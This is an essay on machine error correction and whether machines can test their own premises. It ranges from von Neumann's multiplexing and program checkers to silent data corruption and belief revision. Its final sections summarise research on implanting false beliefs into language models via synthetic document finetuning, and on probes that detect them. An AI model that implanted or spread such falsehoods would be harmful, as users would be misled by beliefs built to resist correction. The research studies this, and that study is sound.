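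He could get below the floor set by the last component only by changing what counts as an output. In the method he called multiplexing, each message travels along a large bundle of wires instead of one, and counts as "yes" if nearly all of them carry a signal. At intervals, the machine shuffles the wires and takes majority votes in groups of three. If 20 per cent of the wires are wrong, one round of perfect voting reduces this to about 10 per cent, a second to 3 per cent and a third to 0.3 per cent. Real voting components sometimes fail, so a few wires will usually be wrong. But if the components are reliable enough, designers can make the chance that the whole bundle gives the wrong message as small as they like by adding wires. That chance never reaches zero, and if somebody wants the answer on a single wire, the last component sets a floor again.

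### When the copies fail together

The formula for three copies assumes that they fail independently. If they don't, voting can be less reliable than using a single copy. Suppose each copy still fails 1 per cent of the time, but always together with exactly one other, and each of the three possible pairs fails 0.5 per cent of the time. Whenever there is a failure, two wrong copies outvote the correct one, so the vote is wrong 1.5 per cent of the time.

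More often, one cause affects all the copies. If a power surge corrupts all three once in a thousand runs, the error rate cannot fall below one in a thousand, however rarely each copy fails on its own and however many more are added to the same supply. Three of Intel's faulty Pentium chips would have returned the same wrong quotient, and three copies of Horizon would presumably have shown the same false £24,000 shortfall at Dalmellington.

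Engineers can reduce the danger of copies failing together by using different chips, separate power supplies and programs written by different teams. But the teams may find the same cases difficult and make the same mistakes. If they all work from one specification, an error in it will affect every version. It is also hard to measure how often copies fail together, because they give the same wrong answer, and people normally notice an error when the copies disagree.

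Reason objected that processes that support one another form one larger process, which might also be wrong. Von Neumann's formulas are consistent with this, since none of them gives an error rate of zero when the parts can fail. They also estimate how often the larger process will be wrong, which an engineer needs to know.

### Checking the answer

Pupils learn to check a subtraction by adding the answer back. In the same way, a program can check an answer without repeating the calculation that produced it. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such checks. Let *f* be the function that somebody wants to compute, and P a program that is supposed to compute it. A checker is another program that can run P on any inputs it likes but cannot look inside it. Given an input *x*, the checker has to satisfy two conditions:

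- if P is correct on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with high probability;
- if P gives the wrong answer for *x*, the checker outputs "incorrect" with high probability.

If P is right about *x* but wrong about another input, either output is acceptable. "Correct" therefore applies only to P's answer for *x*, and P might still be wrong about the next input.

For example, a program that sorts a million names quickly may be long and complicated, but a program that checks its output can be simple. It only has to confirm that each name comes no earlier in the alphabet than the one before it, and that the output contains the same names as the input, each the same number of times.

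A check like this would also have caught the Pentium error. Multiplying the faulty chip's answer by the divisor, 3,145,727, gives a number about 250 short of the original 4,195,835. The same chip could have done this check, because multiplication did not use the defective table.

Blum and Kannan require the checker to be different from, and simpler than, any known program for *f*. Otherwise a programmer could write a second program for *f* and compare their outputs, but the second might contain the same mistake as the first.

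The checker may also have bugs, but it is often short enough that someone can prove it meets its specification, even when a similar proof for P would be impractically long. A wrong answer gets through only if P produces it and the checker accepts it. If each failure happens one time in a thousand and the two are independent, a wrong answer gets through about one time in a million.

The specification still matters. A checker that multiplies the factors together would accept the 1 and 14 from Smith's factoring program.

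### Getting right answers from a faulty program

A checker can show that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't supply the right one. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) presents a method that can recover the right answer for some functions by running the same faulty program on other inputs.

The simplest case is a linear function, which here means one with *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*). Take *f*(*x*) = 7*x*, and keep only the last two digits of every number, so that the possible inputs are 0 to 99. Suppose P should compute this function but gives 85 for *f*(12), when the right answer is 84. Asking again won't help if P always makes this mistake. Instead, choose a random number *r* from 0 to 99 and compute

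P(*x* − *r*) + P(*r*).

If *r* is 30, then *x* − *r* is −18, which counts as 82. P gives 74 for 82 and 10 for 30, and the sum is the correct 84.

This works because *r* and *x* − *r* are each equally likely to be any of the hundred inputs, whatever *x* is. If P is wrong on five inputs, at most five choices of *r* make P(*r*) wrong, and at most five make P(*x* − *r*) wrong. So at most ten choices out of a hundred can spoil the sum, and each trial errs at most 10 per cent of the time. If someone repeats the trial five times, with a new random *r* each time, and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is at most

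10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 per cent. With fifteen trials, it falls to about one in 30,000. Without self-correction, by contrast, a user who needs one of the five bad inputs would get a wrong answer every time.

Von Neumann had to assume that his copies failed independently. Here the random choices of *r* make the trials independent, even though there is only one program and it always makes the same mistakes.

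### What self-correction has to assume

The calculation needs P to be right on most inputs, and someone has to establish this first. The lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* call this step self-testing, and say that both self-testing and self-correction are possible for certain classes of functions. Warmbrand (2003) overstates this by introducing the method as if it worked for any function. The method needs a rule that connects the answer for one input with the answers for others.

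For a linear function, the test is to choose *x* and *y* at random and check whether P(*x*) + P(*y*) equals P(*x* + *y*). According to a theorem in *Linearity Testing*, the share of inputs on which P differs from the nearest linear function is at most 4.5 times the share of these tests that it fails. So if P fails no more than 1 per cent of them, it agrees with some linear function on at least 95.5 per cent of inputs. But the measured failure rate is only an estimate, and a program with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would still pass 300 tests in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

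A program that passes may also be computing the wrong linear function. If a programmer typed 8 instead of 7, P(*x*) + P(*y*) would always equal P(*x* + *y*), and self-correction would reliably produce multiples of 8. Checking whether the self-corrected answer for *x* = 1 is 7 would catch this error, but the tester has to know from another source that 7 is the right number.

P must also behave the same way during and after the test, and the machine must generate random numbers, add, subtract and count votes correctly. These tasks are often simpler than the one P does, and so easier to get right, but self-correction does not check them.

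The method also works for polynomials, functions such as *x*³ + 2*x*, but it requires a more accurate program as the degree (the highest power) rises. In a theorem that *Self-Correcting Polynomial Programs* (1996) attributes to Blum and his colleagues, the program may err on at most 1/(4(*d* + 1)) of inputs for a polynomial of degree *d*. This allows an error rate of about 6 per cent for a cubic, but only about 0.25 per cent at degree 100.

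### Proof assistants and their kernels

Mathematicians and programmers can use a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, to write proofs that a computer checks step by step. Most of the software helps users find proofs, for example by searching for useful theorems or filling in routine algebra. This part is large and probably contains bugs, but in many proof assistants only the kernel can accept a theorem. The kernel is a small program that checks each step against a fixed list of rules. If the rest of the software makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the step, so the user loses time but does not end up with a false theorem.

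People can examine a small kernel far more carefully than the whole system. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is only a few hundred lines long. For some systems, other programmers have written separate checkers, which a user can run on different hardware. An invalid proof would then get through only if every checker accepted it.

The user still relies on several things that the kernel doesn't check. The compiler that translated the kernel into machine instructions might contain a bug, and so might the chip. The axioms might be inconsistent, and by Gödel's second theorem they can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent. The formal statement may also not mean what the user thinks. If she wants a theorem about all prime numbers but accidentally writes a definition that includes only 2, the kernel may well accept a proof of a theorem that is only about 2.

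Lindauer (2003) argued in *Solution (?) to Mathematical Certainty Problem*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that a machine-checked proof does not give certainty. Replying to the logician Harvey Friedman, he granted that a computer might produce an extremely detailed proof in which each step is certain and obvious, and that people might have validated the machine. But he would not bet his life on the machine's answer to a sufficiently complicated problem, as he would on 2 + 2 = 4. He thought people learn only that the machine reported the proof to be valid. For all they know, someone swapped the proofs while they were out of the room. The machine's record may justify great confidence, but Lindauer called this "weak statistical reasoning", not mathematical certainty.

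This seems right about epistemic certainty, because the possibility of a fault remains. But it is fairer to compare a long machine-checked proof with a person working through the same proof than with 2 + 2 = 4. Lindauer himself describes a reader who forgets whether she had reached step 200,021 or 200,201, goes to bed, and finds in the morning that she is no longer certain. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years.

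If a proof is short enough for a reader to keep in mind all at once, a successful check by the kernel adds little to her certainty. With a very long proof, the machine is probably more reliable than she is.

### Silent data corruption

Modern processors do not always fail as visibly as Turing thought broken machines usually did. A chip can produce a wrong result without crashing or raising an alarm, and the software then uses that result as if it were correct. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) points out that it gets past error-correcting codes, the extra digits that computers store with data to detect and repair flipped bits. Such a code can preserve a number that was already wrong when the processor computed it.

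In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) tested hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines for silent errors. They reported that finding the source of one error can take months, and concluded that fault-tolerant software is needed as well as better hardware and detection. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of about one affected machine per 1,000 in the company's fleet.

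Defective chips make errors much more often than this average suggests. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) tested processors already known to cause silent corruption and found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days of continuous checking. Machine-learning chips known to be defective had a median of 916,000 while running real training jobs, or about one every 45 days. The processors tended to make more errors after the first.

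Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so even rare faults matter. Suppose one accelerator in 1,000 has a defect of this kind, which is only a guess based on the figure for Facebook's machines. A training run on 16,000 accelerators would then produce a wrong output about every three days. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini team expected silent corruption to affect training every one to two weeks. The two estimates are reasonably close, especially since many wrong outputs probably have no noticeable effect.

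Obvious failures are more frequent than silent errors. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* mentions that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. But when a run stops, its operators know to restart it from a saved copy. After a silent error, they may carry on training, and by the time they notice, the saved copies may contain the damage too.

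Corrupted numbers are harder to find because they usually don't look strange. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in which a circuit inside a data-centre graphics chip is permanently stuck at 0 or 1. Only 1.01 per cent of the silent corruptions produced infinity or "not a number", the special values that programs can easily test for. Fewer than 40 per cent of the bit-flip events changed just one bit, so researchers who imitate these faults by flipping single bits will miss most of the patterns.

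### Small errors that last

Xia and colleagues corrupted the training of two small language models to see which faults mattered. In 1 per cent of the training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers in the output of one part of the model. They compared the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, with that of undisturbed runs.

The faults that raised the loss most at first mostly faded as training went on. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers used to calculate how much weight each word is given when the model processes another, hardly changed the loss at first but led to some of the largest differences at the end. An engineer who watched only for sudden jumps in the loss would therefore miss some of the most harmful faults.

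Their remedy for these faults is close to Turing's. The machine computes the queries and keys twice, reduces each result to a short fingerprint and compares the fingerprints. If they differ, it repeats the step. For most other parts of the forward calculation, it compares the size of the signals across processors and repeats a step if one processor stands out.

Xia and colleagues also reduced the damage from errors they did not detect. Flipping a single bit in the exponent of a number can make the number 65,536 times larger if the bit was 0, or 65,536 times smaller if it was 1. A correction to the model that is far too large does much more harm than one far too small, so they rescaled the corrections to make more of the dangerous bits 1 already.

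In tests on two somewhat larger models, these measures kept training close to an undisturbed run and added 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time, whereas Turing's bursts at least doubled the work. The increase is smaller mainly because Xia and colleagues repeat only a small part of the calculation, where their experiments showed that other checks would miss the damage.

The evidence is limited because the models were small and the faults were artificial and brief. The recomputation also assumes that a fault will not spoil both attempts in the same way, but a permanent defect in a chip might. Comparing processors with one another is a better defence against such defects, provided that the processors don't all have the same one. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used real faulty machines instead. Xia and colleagues note that this makes the faults realistic, but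 researchers cannot choose where or when they occur.

### Why a false premise gets through

The methods reach different kinds of error, and each relies on something that it does not check:

| Method | Operational errors | Program errors | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition on one machine | intermittent faults | no | the comparison |
| Copies and a vote | faults in a minority of copies | only if the programs differ | the voter and any shared faults |
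| Program checker | those that make this answer wrong | those that make this answer wrong | the checker and the specification |
| Self-correction | if errors are rare across inputs | if errors are rare across inputs | the surrounding arithmetic and the intended function |
| Proof about a program | no | yes, relative to the specification | the kernel, the axioms and the hardware |

None of these methods detects the factual error of the thermometer above the radiator, which reads 77°F and shows 25°C in a room that is really at 20°C. Repeating the conversion gives 25 again, and three copies of the conversion program, given the same reading, agree on 25. A checker that converts 25 back to Fahrenheit gets 77 and accepts the answer. A kernel can verify a proof that the conversion meets its specification. Self-correction would also recover the right conversion of the reading, which is still 25.

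All these methods compare the output with another calculation from the same input, or with a rule that somebody wrote down. Each method assumes that the air at the sensor is as warm as the rest of the room, so its result is the same whether or not that is true. A second thermometer on the opposite wall might show 20 and expose the problem, because it would measure the room again, which recalculation cannot do.

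## Can a machine test its own premises?

A machine that checked its thermometer against a second one would be relying on a new premise, that the two walls should be about equally warm. That premise might be false, for example if the second thermometer were next to a draughty window.

The argument that no machine can test its own premises generalises from cases like this. A program starts from premises that its makers and users supply, and its rules only determine what to do with them. Any test the makers add compares a premise with something else the machine has to rely on, such as a reading, a stored record or another rule. The machine could test that too, but only by relying on something further. Reason's regress of checks had the same structure, but it concerned processes that might be faulty, while this argument applies even to a machine with perfect circuits and no bugs.

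The argument shows that a machine cannot test all its premises at once, because it would have nothing left to test them with. It doesn't follow that there is a premise the machine can never test. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can replace any plank, as long as enough of the others keep them afloat.

### Smith's Machine Certainty Theorem

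Homer Wilson Smith (not the Brian Cantwell Smith who wrote about proofs of correctness) gave the argument a popular form in *Out Going Cause and In Coming Cause* (1993). He claimed that nobody can tell just by watching two events that the first causes the second, however often one follows the other. A machine could model the sequence well enough to predict it, but in his view the model would never include the concept of cause. He brought the idea to a wider public in *Intro to Logic*, which he posted to Usenet, an early network of internet discussion groups.

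Smith called his result the Machine Certainty Theorem. It states that a machine cannot be certain of anything. Smith (2006) defines a machine as any system of parts that affect one another across a distance in space and time. His proof goes roughly as follows:

1. To learn about something at a distance is to be affected by it.
2. An effect does not prove its cause, so whatever learns by being affected learns without certainty.
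3. The parts of a machine are at a distance from one another, so a machine can learn nothing with certainty, even about itself.

He adds that conscious beings are certain that they exist, see colours such as red and green, and can make things happen. He concludes that consciousness is not a machine.

In a 2007 letter, later posted as *CLARKE4* (2013), Smith illustrates the second step with a machine whose two cameras record passers-by for use in court. One night somebody swaps one of its chips. The next day Goober walks past, and the machine records a clear image of Dufus instead. Smith then gives the machine its complete circuit diagrams and cameras that can see inside its case, so it can compare its parts with the diagrams. This doesn't help, because the intruder could also have altered the diagrams or the circuit that makes the comparison. Even if the machine had ten cameras and nine agreed,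 Smith says, it would have grounds for trust but not for certainty.

The second step seems right for events in the outside world, since different causes can produce the same effect. But it applies equally to people, who see Goober only because light from him affects their eyes. Smith accepts this, and *Intro to Logic* says that no observer can be perfectly certain of the external universe, because every observer has to infer causes from their effects in itself. So under his theorem, people are no better able than machines to test a premise about a bridge or a radiator.

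The difference he claims concerns only experience and agency. Like Reason's, his case for experience depends on direct awareness and has the same difficulties. His case for agency is weaker. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people never perceive the power by which the will moves the body, and only find that the movement follows the decision.

Smith's original claim was also about *merely* watching, and many machines can act. Suppose the thermometer can switch the radiator on and off. Once an hour for twenty hours, it tosses an electronic coin, turns on the heat if the coin lands heads, and finds that its reading jumps within a minute in exactly those hours. If the radiator had no effect on the reading, the chance of the tosses matching the jumps would be about one in a million. Since a radiator can't warm a whole room in a minute, the machine also has good reason to doubt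 that its sensor measures the room's temperature. It still relies on other premises, such as that nothing else influenced both the coin and the reading, but it has learned about a cause from its effects and found evidence against one of its own premises.

### Can a computer find the best explanation?

To correct a premise, a machine has to notice that something went wrong and then work out what. The second step takes abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to the best explanation for it. Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*, which discusses philosopher and programmer Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that computers can't do this.

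Its example is a set of documents missing from a bank's safe-deposit box. A corrupt bank official, a relative or space aliens may have stolen them. They may also have caught fire spontaneously, or the owner may have hidden them and lost his memory. More evidence rules out some explanations but suggests new ones, so it never leaves just one. People cope because they see which explanations are relevant, and they suspect the bank official before the local zookeeper. According to Mind Matters, nobody has any idea how to program relevance, and everything a computer knows has to be "painstakingly programmed".

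The first part of this argument is about evidence in general, so it applies to people too. They face the same endless list of explanations and often find the right one, so the length of the list can't make the task impossible. The article also appeals to the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic which it takes to mean that any consistent set of statements has infinitely many models, but that would be just as true of the statements a person believes.

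The claim about programming is out of date. In the 1970s, diagnostic programs already ranked diseases by how well they explained a patient's symptoms, although people had to supply the tables of diseases and symptoms. Language models learn from text which explanations people take seriously, without anyone listing the possible explanations for them. Experiments are needed to find out how reliably they choose. A system can still choose only among explanations that it can represent. A thermometer that stores only temperatures can't identify a radiator as the cause of a wrong reading. People have a similar problem when an explanation hasn't occurred to them, as happened when the designers of the Thule radar forgot about the moon.

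### Withdrawing a premise

Programs that can give up their own premises have existed for decades. Suppose the route planner's premises are that the Mill Road bridge is open, that ambulances cross an open bridge in two minutes, and that their position trackers work. If a tracker then shows an ambulance stopped at the bridge for fifteen minutes, the three premises can't all be true.

A truth maintenance system, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, stores each belief with the reasons for it. When the planner meets a contradiction, it traces these reasons back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them, along with every conclusion that depended on that assumption and has no other support. If it gives up "the bridge is open", it also drops the route across the bridge and the arrival time calculated from that route. It keeps "the hospital has a free bed", because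 that information came from the hospital.

In Doyle's system, a programmer can enter a statement either unconditionally or as a default, which the program accepts unless something counts against it. The program can withdraw only the defaults. If "the bridge is open" is a default, the planner can withdraw it as soon as the tracker contradicts it. If the programmer entered it unconditionally, the planner has to attribute the contradiction to the tracker or the crossing time, and will keep sending ambulances to a closed bridge.

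The theory of belief revision describes how a rational reasoner should change its mind. In the best-known version, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, a reasoner that receives new information adds it, keeps its beliefs consistent if it can, and gives up as little as possible. Logic usually allows several ways to do this, so the reasoner must also rank its beliefs by how reluctant it would be to give them up. Since bridges close for repairs fairly often, the planner might rank "the bridge is open" near the bottom.

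The ranking is itself another premise. This version of the theory also requires the reasoner to accept all new information, so a false report could replace a true belief with a false one. Later versions let the reasoner reject new information, but it then needs a way to decide how much to trust a report.

### How much evidence does it take?

Probability theory provides one. Let *h* be the premise that the bridge is open and *e* a new observation. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the planner should assign to *h* after learning *e*:

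P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*)P(*h*) / [P(*e* | *h*)P(*h*) + P(*e* | not *h*)P(not *h*)].

The arithmetic is easier with odds. If the planner gives the premise that the bridge is open a probability of 0.99, the odds in its favour are 99 to 1. Suppose the bridge is actually closed, and the planner makes three independent observations, each ten times more likely if the bridge is closed than if it is open. Each observation divides the odds by ten, so they fall to 9.9 to 1, 0.99 to 1 and finally 0.099 to 1. The probability that the bridge is open falls from 0.99 to 0.91, 0.50 and finally 0.09, so three observations are enough to largely correct the planner's mistake.

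A planner that starts out more confident needs more evidence:

| Probability at the start | After 1 observation | After 3 | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00001 |
| 0.999999 | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row follows from the formula. If P(*h*) is 1, then P(not *h*) is 0, so the second term in the denominator is also 0 and the fraction equals 1 whatever the planner observes. The only exception is an observation that would be impossible if the bridge were open. In that case the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

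A machine cannot correct a premise that it is built to treat as certain. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended never assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone does not settle. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Uncertainty about its premises is therefore an advantage in a machine that is meant to be reliable.

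Human certainty is usually less rigid. Reed, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes being supremely convinced of something from being unable to give it up. A person can be completely convinced and still change her mind when she meets compelling evidence. A mother may be unable to give up the belief that her son is innocent of murder, yet be tortured by doubt. If a machine changes its probabilities only by Bayes' theorem, then once it assigns a claim a probability of 1, it is completely confident in that claim and unable to revise it.

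Updating relies on premises of its own. If all three observations came from one confused driver, they are worth little more than one, and the probability should stay near 0.91. The update also assumes that each observation is ten times more likely if the bridge is closed. The planner could estimate this ratio from past records, but it would then be assuming that the records are accurate. The list of alternatives can also contain an unstated certainty. If the planner considers only "open" and "closed", it gives no probability to the possibility that its map shows the bridge in the wrong place. Any further evidence will then only move probability between those two answers.

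### Which premise is at fault?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist can never test a hypothesis by itself. A prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with other premises, for example about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other premises is false, but logic does not determine which.

Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated using Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and gave up the premise that astronomers knew all the planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had calculated it would be. Mercury was straying too, and Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's path with a new theory of gravity, so this time Newton's theory was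 at fault.

In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point from physical theories to beliefs in general. He held that people can keep believing any statement, whatever happens, by changing their other beliefs drastically enough. He also held that no statement, not even a law of logic, is immune to revision.

A machine can deal with Duhem's problem by testing the same premise alongside different ones. Suppose the planner initially gives a 1 per cent chance that the bridge is closed and a 5 per cent chance that any one tracker is faulty. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a tracker shows an ambulance standing at the bridge exactly when the bridge is closed or the tracker is faulty. When one ambulance appears to be stuck, the probability that its tracker is faulty rises to 84 per cent, while the probability that the bridge is closed rises to only 17 per cent. If a second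 ambulance with its own tracker also appears to be stuck, the probability that the bridge is closed rises to 80 per cent, and the probability that the first tracker is faulty falls to 24 per cent.

Neither signal alone tested the premise about the bridge. But the two tests relied on different trackers, and it would be quite a coincidence if both were faulty. The result is not certain, and like a vote among copies, it would be much weaker if a single fault could affect both trackers.

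### Do people test all their premises?

Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that a complete test makes sense. In notes published as *On Certainty*, he wrote that anyone who tried to doubt everything "would not get as far as doubting anything". A dispatcher who wonders whether a bridge is open can phone the police, but while calling she doesn't wonder whether telephones exist or whether "open" still means what it did yesterday. Wittgenstein compared the propositions that people exempt from doubt to the hinges on which a door turns.

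Calling a machine's built-in premises its hinges doesn't settle whether they need further defence. Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, have built a reply to scepticism on Wittgenstein's idea of hinges, but Reed thinks the certainty involved is only psychological. If someone cannot doubt a proposition but has no good reasons to believe it, her inability to doubt it is just a fact about her, and the proposition may be false. If she has good reasons, they make the belief certain, and her inability to doubt it adds nothing.

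People can also revise propositions they once didn't question. Wittgenstein wrote in about 1950 that, within the system of beliefs he shared with his contemporaries, it was certain that nobody had ever been on the moon. The claim was true until the moon landing in 1969, after which most people changed their minds without any trouble.

People therefore seem to be in much the same position as machines. People take their first premises from their upbringing, language and senses, and can test some of these only by relying on others. A dispatcher has many more ways to test a premise than the thermometer, because she can look out of the window, go to the bridge or ask somebody who disagrees with her. But engineers can give a machine cameras and wheels, and let it ask people questions. Any advantage people have in testing their premises is therefore one of degree, and depends on which machine they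 are compared with.

### Stopping without certainty

If neither people nor machines can finish testing their premises, it may seem strange that they ever act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again, because another count would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. Such a machine may seem unable ever to halt, because it can never be certain that it has finished. Telling it to stop when it is 99.9 per cent sure doesn't seem to help, because it can apparently never be certain that it has reached that level.

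A machine can be 99.9 per cent sure of something without knowing that it is that sure. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 that a batch is right, and that a right batch is ten times as likely to pass an inspection as a wrong one. The odds begin at 9 to 1, and three successful inspections raise them to 90, 900 and then 9,000 to 1. The stored probability is now about 0.9999. The program compares this number with its threshold of 0.999 and stops. A fault in the comparison could make it stop too early or too late, but the machine can carry out the comparison without being certain of it.

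Bostrom's agent keeps counting for another reason. It values every increase in the probability of success, however small, and it loses nothing by counting. If it did lose something, it would have a reason to stop. Suppose a bad batch would cost £1,000 and the chance that the batch is bad is one in 10,000. Another inspection can then save at most 10 pence on average, so it isn't worth paying a pound for one. Similarly, a route planner that puts the probability that the bridge is open at 0.09 can send the next ambulance another way without finding out whether it is open.

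### Putting a false premise into a language model

The planner keeps its premises in a list, where a programmer can mark each one as open to revision. A language model has no such list, and what it treats as true depends on billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on text. But researchers can give it a false premise and see whether it finds the error.

In one method, synthetic document finetuning, a second model writes thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat a false statement as true, and researchers train the first model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false statements, usually putting one at a time into Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. For each statement they used 40,000 synthetic documents, which cost about 80 dollars to write, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The statements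 ranged from claims about events after the model's original training data ended, through false news and subtle technical errors, to obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The trained models often used the false statements in tasks that did not mention them. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F, instead of the correct 350°F, could use the wrong temperature when writing code for an oven. Slocum and colleagues also tried asserting the falsehood in a carefully written prompt, and the model used it but often gave it up under pressure. Editing the model's internal numbers directly worked inconsistently.

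They then asked the trained models to scrutinise themselves. In one test, they told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this only slightly reduced agreement with the false statements. In 2022 Kansas voters defeated a constitutional amendment to remove abortion protections, but a model trained on the opposite result continued to report that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent, citing "verified information". A model that had received the false story only in its prompt corrected it.

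Asking for criticism worked better, but mainly on the obvious falsehoods. The researchers showed a trained model a passage containing its false statement, told it that another model with some false beliefs had written the passage, and asked it to find the error. The Kansas model quibbled about a detail and repeated that the amendment had passed. The gravity model, which used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, identified the law as false when asked to criticise it. This fits the remark in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* that language models have something more like a collection of belief-like tendencies than crisp beliefs that anyone can easily check.

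Longer thinking made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues trained six of the false statements into Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). While reasoning, it switched between the true claim and the false one in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. When it did switch, it usually moved to the truth on the obvious falsehoods and to the falsehood on the more plausible ones. In one case its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

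In one experiment, every training document began with a warning that it was synthetic and was meant to make a language model believe something false. The model could easily recognise such documents as untrustworthy if asked, but training on them still implanted all but the obvious falsehoods about as well as training on documents without the warning.

These results make sense if a reasoner can test a premise only against its other premises. An inverse cube law conflicts with much of the physics the model has learned, while a false result for one vote in Kansas conflicts with very little. The synthetic documents also backed the false result with a consistent story about turnout and campaign strategy. A person who had read thousands of consistent reports of the wrong result probably wouldn't discover the error by reflection either, though she might look up the correct one.

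The models agreed with the implanted falsehood substantially less when a simulated web search returned a detailed true account. This is not reassuring, because the original, untrained model often accepted a detailed false account when the search returned one. The models were behaving rather like the reasoner that has to accept every new report.

### Traces inside the model

A model might repeat a falsehood while its internal activity still represents the statement as false. Slocum and colleagues looked for this with probes, simple statistical tests fitted to that activity to separate true statements from false ones. After synthetic document finetuning, an ordinary probe usually classed the implanted statement as true and the correct one as false, except for the most obvious falsehoods.

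A stricter probe picked out most of the false statements in a smaller model in which researchers had implanted 20 false and 20 true ones. It missed all the false statements about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Even where it succeeded, the probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' wording rather than disbelief, because the documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. This wording could also explain why trained models, when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, often named the implanted one.

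Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever statement appeared in a marked place in its prompt, which is very close to a machine that takes its premises as given. They tested it with simple questions about false statements that had not appeared in its training, and counted an answer only if the model acted on the statement without mentioning where it came from. The original model did this 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training with 100 false statements, and to 86 per cent with 10,000. But when a user twice told the model that it was wrong, it gave up its premises more easily than a model trained on a single falsehood.

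Both studies mostly used models much smaller than the most capable ones. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models held the implanted falsehoods at least as firmly as smaller ones. Sutradhar and Roger, who tested nothing above 27 billion parameters, think that more capable models might notice that such falsehoods conflict with what they already know. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that developers may not have trained models to question what they take to be true.

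Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside their models, using a method that translates activity in the middle layers into the words it points towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while a model processed a statement. In the original model, these words came up much more strongly for false statements than for true ones. In a model trained on one particular falsehood, they still came up more strongly for other false statements, but not for that one.

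## Do today's language models find and correct their own errors?

Researchers planted the false Kansas result, but the errors that language models make on their own are usually more ordinary, such as misreading a question or multiplying incorrectly. A model often has everything it needs to detect these mistakes. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether it does so when asked to check its answer.

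How well models correct their errors depends a lot on the information they have. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer using only its own judgement. With external feedback, it also receives outside information, such as a failed test, a search result or a message that the answer is wrong. Some early claims that models could correct themselves came from experiments that supplied external feedback, though the papers put little emphasis on it.

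### Looking again without help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again, for up to two rounds. GPT-4 at first solved 95.5 per cent of a sample of grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection, but its score fell to 91.5 per cent after one round of review and 89.0 per cent after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one round of review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent. None of the review prompts they tried raised accuracy above its starting level.

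Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. But each question has five options, so guessing a new option each time an answer was marked wrong would have raised accuracy to about 88 per cent after two rounds.

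When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers for two rounds, they solved 83.0 per cent of the word problems. Von Neumann's method of copying and voting, applied as a majority vote among nine separate answers, required the same number of responses and solved 88.2 per cent.

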